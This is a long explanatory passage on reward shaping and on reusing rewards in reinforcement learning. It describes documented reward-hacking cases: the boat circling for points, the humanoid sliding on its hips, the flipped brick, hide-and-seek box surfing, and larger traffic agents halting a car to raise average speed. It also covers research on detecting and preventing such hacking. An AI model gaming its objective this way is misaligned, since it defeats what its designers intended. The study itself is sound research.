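The old potential does affect learning, though. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows how for Q-learning and similar methods, which store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. One learner receives a potential-based bonus, while another receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts, and under most common rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. A potential therefore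 works like an initial guess about which states are good. Experience can correct a bad guess, but Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

The grid with lava gives an idea of what a badly fitting potential does. Straight-line distance is a sensible guide in an open room. Once there is lava in the way, it can lead the agent into the lava instead of through the gap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared it with a potential based on the shortest safe path, recalculated for each layout:

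| Bonus | Success after training | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 29% |

Each row is an average over ten agents that could see a 7 × 7 area, and "early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million steps. The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths compared with no bonus, which would matter for a robot that learns outside a simulator. Individual runs varied too much to tell whether the potential also slowed learning.

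An accurate potential can also hinder learning. When the agents saw only a 5 × 5 area and the obstacle was a wall, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten agents without a bonus learned it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a fast-flying drone. At 9 m/s, the drone succeeded in 44% of attempts when its reward was based on the shortest path, and in none when it was based on straight-line distance. These rewards did not have the exact potential-based form, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether they also changed the best behaviour.

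### Conditions that are easy to break

The proof requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends an episode. If the potential is the distance a robot has moved forward, and the designer forgets to set it to zero when a fall ends the episode, a robot that dives forward keeps the reward for the dive. Setting it to zero makes the robot lose all its accumulated potential when it falls.

The correct rule has a side effect when potentials are negative, such as when the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Any step that ends the episode, including a step into lava, raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal in the 9 × 9 grid, stepping into lava earns a straight-line bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes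 the best behaviour. But the agent has to learn this, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar correctly predicted that deaths would rise early in training.

Time limits are harder to handle. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged there, which introduces an error of at most γ^T times the largest potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is about 4% of the largest potential for their limit of 324 steps, but it would be 37% for a limit of 100 steps. Setting the potential to zero can also cause problems. In one of Müller and Kudenko's tests, the potentials were so negative that agents received a large bonus for running out of time, and some kept returning to where an earlier episode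 had been cut off.

The discount factor γ in the bonus has to match the one in the return. Suppose a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a learner whose discount factor is 0.99. In the row of squares, a step right adds 3, and the step back subtracts 3 one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.97. Each lap therefore gains 0.03, which is enough to break the guarantee.

**Finite training.** The theorem concerns the best policies, and training may stop long before it finds one. With a discount factor below 1, the bonus for a single step can even have the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, an improvement smaller than

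$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

earns a negative bonus. Take a robot that walks at 1 m/s and chooses an action 50 times a second, so it moves 2 cm per step. If its potential is the number of metres covered and γ is 0.99, every step beyond about the first 2 m has a negative bonus although the robot is still making progress.

Adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in terminal states changes the bonus for ordinary steps by a small fixed amount. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can affect whether an agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents in a grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, only one of the constants they tried for each set of initial Q-values let the agents find the best route within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum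 to climb out of a valley, agents using neural networks learned reliable solutions with only two of the constants they tried.

Wiewiora's equivalence is exact when each estimate is stored separately in a table. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the initial guess for a state can be distorted before the agent visits it. PPO's value network must also learn to predict returns that include the bonus, which may be difficult if the potential depends on a map that the robot cannot see.

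This could explain the three agents that failed with the shortest-path potential, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a different explanation instead. With a negative potential, an agent that stays far from the goal earns a small positive bonus at each step, and the failed agents collected more undiscounted reward by running out of time than by reaching the goal. The researchers added a constant to the potential so that idling brought a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the idling bonus alone does not account for the failures.

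Results on robots are also mixed. *MAPL* (2026) learns rewards for locomotion from preferences about several aspects of the movement, and potential-based shaping improved its training on four tasks. But when the researchers combined shaping with rewards written by a language model or with an older preference-based method, training often became unstable or levelled off early. They attribute this to badly structured rewards. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) notes that choosing a potential that speeds up learning remains difficult in robotics.

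### Penalties that do change the best behaviour

Most of the penalties in a walking reward are not potential-based. An energy penalty depends on the action as well as the state. A posture penalty applies at every step, so the total penalty for leaning for five seconds is about five times that for leaning for one. A potential-based version would instead penalise the robot when it starts to lean and give it an offsetting reward when it straightens up. Likewise, ANYmal's penalty on vertical velocity applies to a jump both on the way up and on the way down. If a designer reuses these penalties for a new target, they keep affecting which behaviour is best, however long training lasts.

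For walking, this is usually what the designer wants. The theorem implies that rewriting a posture penalty as a potential would make it safe to carry over to any target, but the penalty would no longer favour good posture in the final policy, because two gaits that earned the same return without it would still do so with it. A designer who reuses a reward must therefore decide what each term is for. Terms that express a real preference, such as low energy use, must stay as they are and be checked against the new target. Terms that only help the robot learn are candidates for the potential-based form.

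ANYmal's air-time bonus is one such term, but it is not potential-based, and a robot could in principle collect it repeatedly by stepping on the spot. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively written shaping rewards of this kind can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and lead to erratic movement.

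## Robots that move without their feet and other exploited rewards

A reward function specifies only part of a task. The rule that ends an episode, the simulator's physics and the limits of the play area also restrict what an agent can do. When one of these changes, the same reward can produce very different behaviour.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers. One involves a standard benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to walk forward as fast as it can. When Batra and colleagues removed one rule from the benchmark, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

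### What the missing rule had been doing

The missing rule was a termination rule, which ended the episode whenever the torso dropped below a minimum height. This saves computation, because a robot that has fallen rarely makes further progress. It also helps the algorithm credit the right actions. The algorithm evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it, so if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for wasted energy also count against the good steps that came before. Ending the episode at the fall excludes those penalties.

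The rule also excluded every way of moving with a low torso, so the reward did not need a term for staying upright.

Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many different gaits as possible, rather than the fastest walker. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They had assumed that a value of 0 was impossible, but without the height rule, their search found a policy with values near 0 for both feet.

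Dharna and colleagues describe the search method, PPGA, as based on novelty search, which rewards behaviour that the system has not produced before. But PPGA did not reward novelty alone. According to the pseudocode in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method starts from one policy and estimates how to change its parameters to raise the task objective f, and how to change them to raise each behaviour measure m, such as the contact time of one foot. It then makes a batch of new policies by moving the parameters in random combinations of these directions:

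$$c_0\nabla f+\sum_j c_j\nabla m_j$$

PPGA ranks the combinations by how much the new policies improve an archive of different behaviours. A policy improves the archive if it behaves in a way that no stored policy does, or if it does the task better than the stored policy that behaves most like it. Sliding on the hips therefore only had to be the best way found so far of moving with both feet off the ground, even if it was slower than walking. The task allowed this behaviour, but an ordinary algorithm that only maximised the return might never have settled on it.

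Dharna and colleagues compare it with an earlier experiment on a six-legged robot. In that experiment, a related search method called MAP-Elites found a way for the robot to flip upside down and move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

A designer who copies a walking reward into new code can easily leave out the termination rule, since it is not part of the formula. The designer may also have good reason to drop it, for example if the new task is crawling. Either way, the reward applies to behaviour that the rule used to prevent.

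### A boat, a brick and a game of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The reward was the game's score, which goes up when the boat hits targets along the route but does not directly depend on progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

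The boat earned a higher score by circling than it could have by finishing the course normally, so it was not stuck at a local optimum, as the bicycle that rode in circles may have been. The score was itself a reused reward. Its designers wrote it for people, who usually understand that they should finish the race even though the points come from the targets. Krakovna's *Specification gaming* treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based.

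In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only success, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. In the simplest published version with all three stages, the agent receives 0.125 per step when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when it has grasped the brick, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The brick counts as grasped if it is at least 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it.

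While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues once measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna's article gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's underside, but one of its authors corrected this in a reply to a reader. The agent received a fixed bonus once the underside was more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick was enough to earn that bonus, whereas a reward proportional to height would have given the agent a reason to raise the flipped brick further, perhaps by putting it upside down on the other one.

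If the faulty version used the published values, the mistake probably made flipping an easy local optimum but not the best behaviour under the reward. An episode lasts 150 steps, so the grasping term could add at most 37.5, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. Popov and colleagues also report a failure that involved no measurement error. The agent sometimes held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

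In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward during the first 40% of each episode, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare.

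Dharna and colleagues write that the space originally had no boundary, and that the hiders would always win by using their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that the agents ran endlessly with a box only in rare cases, so it is unclear how often they learned to do this. The researchers enclosed the space with walls and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider that was out of sight but out of bounds would then receive −9 instead of 1.

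The agents later found other gaps in the simulation. After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move even when they were not standing on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes in place before building their shelter.

### Reward, environment or safeguard

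The four main cases had different causes:

| Case | What earned reward | What the agent did | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Moving forward, in a search for varied foot contact | Slid along on its hips | Removed safeguard |
| Boat | Hitting targets that reappeared | Circled in a lagoon | Reward |
| Brick | Having the wrong point on the brick above 3 cm | Flipped the brick | Reward |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying out of sight | Ran away without end | Environment |

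Dharna and colleagues also separate faults in the reward from faults in the environment, but they call the distinction fuzzy because the two define the task together. The classification often depends on the repair. In one experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the area's boundary worked, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a fault in the environment. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a fault in the reward. The humanoid could also be repaired in either way, by restoring the height rule or by adding a penalty for a low torso.

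Even the boat's reward was faulty only in combination with its environment, because circling would soon have stopped earning points if the targets had not reappeared. Similarly, in another StarCraft II experiment, agents earned reward for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. That is reasonable when damage is permanent, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate. Against Protoss units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the fight.

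### When two rewards can disagree

In all these cases, the researchers discovered the problem by looking at the trained agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out such problems in advance. They compare a *proxy*, the reward used in training, with the *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

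$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a disagreement.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy reverses the order and the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, ignoring the kitchen produces some ties but never reverses the order.

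Wrong weights can cause the same problem as missing terms. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room cleaned, while the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 under the proxy and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3.

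These examples assume that the robot picks a definite set of rooms. If it can also choose at random, even the proxy that counts two of three equally valuable rooms becomes hackable. Compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that cleans the whole house with a probability of 1/6 and otherwise does nothing:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
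| Clean everything with probability 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Choosing between these two at random can produce any return in between, depending on the probabilities. Suppose a third policy is 30% of the way from worst to best under one reward and 50% of the way under the other. Choosing the best policy 40% of the time and the worst policy otherwise would be better than the third policy under the first reward and worse under the second, so the pair would be hackable. Every policy must be the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, and both rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

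Skalse and colleagues extend this result to policies that choose actions using only the current state. Over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. A safe proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

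A potential-based bonus passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a reward carried over to a different target almost never passes. A hackable reward may still train a good policy. In the example where the kitchen is worth 3, the robot earns most under the proxy by cleaning all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a disagreement even if training on the proxy would never find the truly better policy. They call for experiments on when hacking happens in practice.

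### What happened as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment of this kind. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the wrong weight to one of the designer's goals. Others substituted a different quantity for a goal, or measured a goal in only part of the environment.

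They then trained agents of varying capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

One of the sudden falls occurred in a task where cars from a slip road joined a motorway. The true reward favoured short journey times, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with smaller networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stationary car never reached their destination.

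Factors other than network size also mattered. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward in Riverraid, and finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic environment. A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward was not enough to prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in only one of the environments they tested, the motorway with speed as the proxy.

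The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the game's real score, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start. Whether the insulin result is bad also depends on whose goals count. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which a patient who could afford it might prefer.

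Many of these networks were very small. The one that Pan and colleagues trusted as a safe comparison on the motorway had a single layer of four units. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how large a network has to be before it exploits a particular reward, but the results do show that a flaw may stay hidden until someone reuses the reward with a stronger learner.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing the actions of a new policy with those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

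### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also compares policies with a trusted one, but does so during training and takes into account the states the agent reaches. It defines reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions this policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

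On the motorway, for example, higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Since drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, this correlation is almost no guide to what happens if one does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows as the new policy's states and actions diverge from the reference policy's.

They prove a guarantee for this approach. Let G be the improvement in true return over the reference policy, and P the improvement in proxy return, each divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, then

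$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right)$$

D is the χ² divergence between the two policies. It is 0 when both visit the same states and actions equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. For example, if r = 0.8, P = 1 and D = 1, the true return improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If D rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the reference.

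Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in three of the environments that Pan and colleagues had used, among others. For insulin, they reversed the roles of the two rewards, so that the proxy emphasised cost and the true reward measured health. They also tested a penalty that compared only the probabilities of actions, as developers commonly do when they train language models on human preferences. The median true rewards, where higher is better, were:

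| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The insulin results show why it matters to include states in the penalty. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little, but over many doses it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions stays small when this happens, while a penalty that includes states increases because the glucose levels are unusual.

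These figures are also somewhat favourable, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. In the COVID-19 simulation, even the better penalty closed only a small part of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, which is the main limitation for a designer reusing a reward. If the reference policy walks upright, the penalty would discourage a humanoid from sliding on its hips, but it would also discourage jumping, because a walker never reaches those heights and speeds. The protection is therefore weakest when the new target requires new behaviour.

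In more recent work on control, designers still rely largely on repairs made after watching the agent. One robot from 2025, for example, rolled only after its designers locked its hips. Dharna and colleagues advise designers to test every new reward repeatedly and to keep distrusting it even after extensive testing. They chose the accounts in their collection for being surprising, so it can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail.

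## A map with unseen lava: treating an old reward as evidence of intent

An agent that maximises a reused reward acts on every value it assigns, including those for situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the old reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and planning cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

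In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer tunes the reward on maps with only these terrains, until the robot gets there quickly and mostly keeps off the grass. The robot then moves to a place with lava. The designer's goal is the same, but the reward was never tuned for lava. If the reward is a list of weights, the weight for lava may be zero because nobody set it. If it depends on a classifier trained to recognise grass, dirt and targets, the classifier will label lava as one of the three more or less arbitrarily. In both cases, the route with the highest return may go through the lava.

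### From one reward to many possible rewards

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a path ξ, the features φ(ξ) could be the number of cells of each terrain that the robot crosses, and w is the list of weights:

$$R(\xi;w)=w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The designer wrote a proxy with weights w̃. The weights that would capture what the designer wants, w\*, are unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment M̃, as judged by the true reward:

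$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here φ̃ is the average of each feature when the robot follows the proxy in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at high values almost always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward:

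$$P(w^{*}=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone has seen the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen. Without Z(w), weights that assign a high reward to every path would seem likely, although they would give the designer no reason to choose this proxy over another.

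The robot then needs a way to act on these probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample W of possible weights and choose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_{w\in W}w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

This is a form of *risk-averse planning*.

### An example with grass and lava

Suppose reaching the target is known to be worth 5, and the two features are the numbers of grass and lava cells on the path. The true weight on grass is either −1 or 1, and the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or 10. All six combinations are equally likely at first.

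The training map has no lava. One route to the target crosses three grass cells and the other stays on dirt. The designer can choose a proxy reward that gives −1 or 1 for grass, and both options give 0 for lava. The designer chooses −1, so the robot takes the dirt route.

If the true weight on grass is −1, the dirt route is worth 5 and the grass route 2. With β = 1, the probability that the designer would choose this proxy is

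$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{2}}\approx 0.95$$

If the true weight is 1, the routes are worth 5 and 8, and the probability is only 0.05. The weight on lava does not affect either figure because neither route crosses any. The robot can now be 95% sure that the designer dislikes grass, but the three possible weights on lava each still have a probability of one third.

On the new map, the robot can cross one lava cell, cross two grass cells or stay at the start:

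| Choice | Old reward | Average over candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross lava | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Cross grass | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old reward favours the lava route. So does the average, because the weights of −10 and 10 cancel out. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the unknown terrain could equally be a magic carpet that carries the robot to the gold. Averaging would avoid the lava if bad surprises were larger than good ones under the prior. With a best case of 2 instead of 10, for example, the lava route would average 2.3. Hadfield-Menell described risk aversion as a way to build in this assumption without specifying the prior so precisely.

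### Choosing a reference point

Adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case, although it makes no difference when the robot maximises a single reward. Suppose the lava feature is the number of lava cells minus one. Every candidate still ranks the three choices as before. But the lava route now has a feature value of 0, so uncertainty about lava no longer affects it, and its worst case is 5. The grass route has a feature value of −1, and its worst case falls to −7 when the lava weight is 10, so the robot crosses the lava.

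Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because arbitrary constants in the inferred rewards influenced the minimum more than the rewards themselves did. The solution is to choose a reference point that has the same value under every candidate reward. This choice also determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the reference point is the starting state, the robot tends to stay there. If it is the average of the features seen in training, the robot tries to behave as it did in training. The second option worked best in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

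They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it over the whole path. The stepwise method can use different sets of sampled weights for different terrains, while the whole-path method needs a single set that represents the worst case for every terrain at once.

### The lava experiments

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often the robot entered lava under two methods, maximising the proxy and using inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

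In the simplest variant, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always indicated the same terrain during training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so both rewards are plausible under the inference, and the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors register as one. In both variants, inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that entered lava.

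The other two variants had no feature for lava. In each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

In the *raw observations* variant, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. Other weightings of the same numbers would have led to the same behaviour in training but penalised lava. The inference gave these weightings similar probabilities, and the robot avoided the lava about as well as when it had a feature for lava.

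In the *classifier features* variant, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. This was much harder for every method. A lava cell mislabelled as a target appears to be worth ten times as much as dirt, and one such error can attract the robot. If the classifier made this mistake with one lava cell in ten, a map with ten lava cells would have a 65% chance of containing at least one false target. The inference also had to explain behaviour based on the labels with a linear function of the raw numbers, although the labels are not a linear function of them.

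No human designer took part in these experiments. The researchers chose the proxies at random in the first two variants and calculated them from fixed values in the others. The results therefore support the inference and planning, but the experiments didn't test the assumption about how people choose rewards.

### What the method has to assume

Booth and colleagues' study of practitioners gives some reason to doubt that assumption. One participant's reward favoured drinking for ever, and inverse reward design would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. A moderate β allows for mistakes but treats them as unrelated, whereas most participants shared the habit of judging situations one by one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is simple and call for studies with people.

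The calculation also requires knowing the behaviour that each alternative proxy would have produced. In a small grid, a planner can compute this quickly. For a walking robot, it could require a training run per proxy. At four minutes each, 1,000 runs would take almost three days. One of the approximations in *Inverse Reward Design* avoids these runs by treating the robot's behaviours in training as if they were expert demonstrations and inferring the reward from them.

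Treating an old reward as evidence of intent requires a record of the environments in which the designer tested it. That record may be missing when the reward comes from openly available code. If the record wrongly includes a map with a shortcut through lava, the reward's zero weight on lava looks like a deliberate decision that lava is harmless. If it omits a terrain that the designer did test, the robot may avoid that terrain for no reason. For a commercial robot, Hadfield-Menell imagines a warehouse fitted out to resemble the homes it will work in, which would at least leave a clear record.

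The inference can't find the true reward if it isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. A linear reward without a constant term values yellow at the sum of its values for red and green, so no set of weights can penalise both lava and grass while rewarding the target.

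A worst-case planner can miss rewards, because it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. In the worked example, if reaching the target were worth 1 instead of 5, crossing the grass would have a worst case of −1 and the robot would stay at the start. If lava surrounded the target, the robot would stay at the start even if the lava were harmless. Sampling more candidates cannot make the planner less cautious, because an extra candidate can lower a path's worst case but never raise it.

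A milder rule subtracts a penalty that depends on the amount of uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a penalty in a grid with a single tile of unknown reward, using rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. When the agent planned with the average reward, crossing the tile was worth 8.0 and going around it 5.2, so the agent crossed. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent went around. The designer can adjust the penalty, but the old reward doesn't determine how large it should be.

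All of this also assumes that the designer still wants the same thing. If the designer now wants the robot to jump instead of walk, worst-case planning would tend to keep it near the ground, as would a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

### Asking the designer

The obvious way to get missing information is to ask for it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that books flights. The user wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The user adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop one, and never notices that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights. The finished reward shows only which flight was best, not how the user would rank the others.

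Their method asks the user to choose between a few reward functions, selected to make the answer as informative as possible. Here one reward would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. A user who chooses the second reveals a dislike of overnight flights. Choosing the best of five candidate rewards has five possible outcomes, whereas comparing them in pairs can produce any of 120 complete rankings.

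In simulations, after as few as five answers, small questions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Well-chosen questions did better still and often recovered the true reward. However, the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the method assumed, so real users may be harder to learn from.

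Asking about lava also requires an environment that contains it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore asks questions about successive batches of environments that the agent encounters in use, and has the agent plan cautiously while it is still learning. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which the current reward would do badly and shows them to the designer. Robotics experts confirmed that the cases it found led to undesirable behaviour. But it can only search the range of environments it is given, so someone must already have thought to include lava.

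*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the designer's proxy and corrects it. A person compares the behaviour the proxy produces with that of a safe reference policy, the method updates the proxy, and the cycle repeats. It repeats partly because a reward can match its data well and still fail once an agent optimises it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* attributes such failures mainly to the agent reaching situations that are rare in the data.

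### Combining several rewards

A designer could also write a separate reward for each training environment, as Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to do in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Their method estimates the one true reward behind these rewards by multiplying their probabilities under each candidate for the true reward. Thirty people tried this in grids and sixty with a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, they took 51.4% less time than when writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour in new environments had 69.8% less *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable true return.

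The researchers showed participants the desired path, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted. The advantage largely disappeared when each grid contained all five terrains, or only two of them. Because Ratner and colleagues plan with the average reward, a terrain missing from every training environment still poses the same problem.

Rewards from different sources may also contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider four flights:

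| Price | Duration |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

One reward penalises an hour nine times as heavily as a dollar and selects the one-hour flight, while the other does the reverse and selects the $1 flight. At least one must be wrong, and multiplying probabilities then makes every candidate reward look unlikely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead keep the trade-offs in between as possibilities. If an hour matters as much as a dollar, the $2 flight is best, and if it matters twice as much, the $6 flight is. An assistant that considers all of these can check with the user before it books. This protection comes from assuming less about what the two rewards reveal, so the assistant can also do less without asking.

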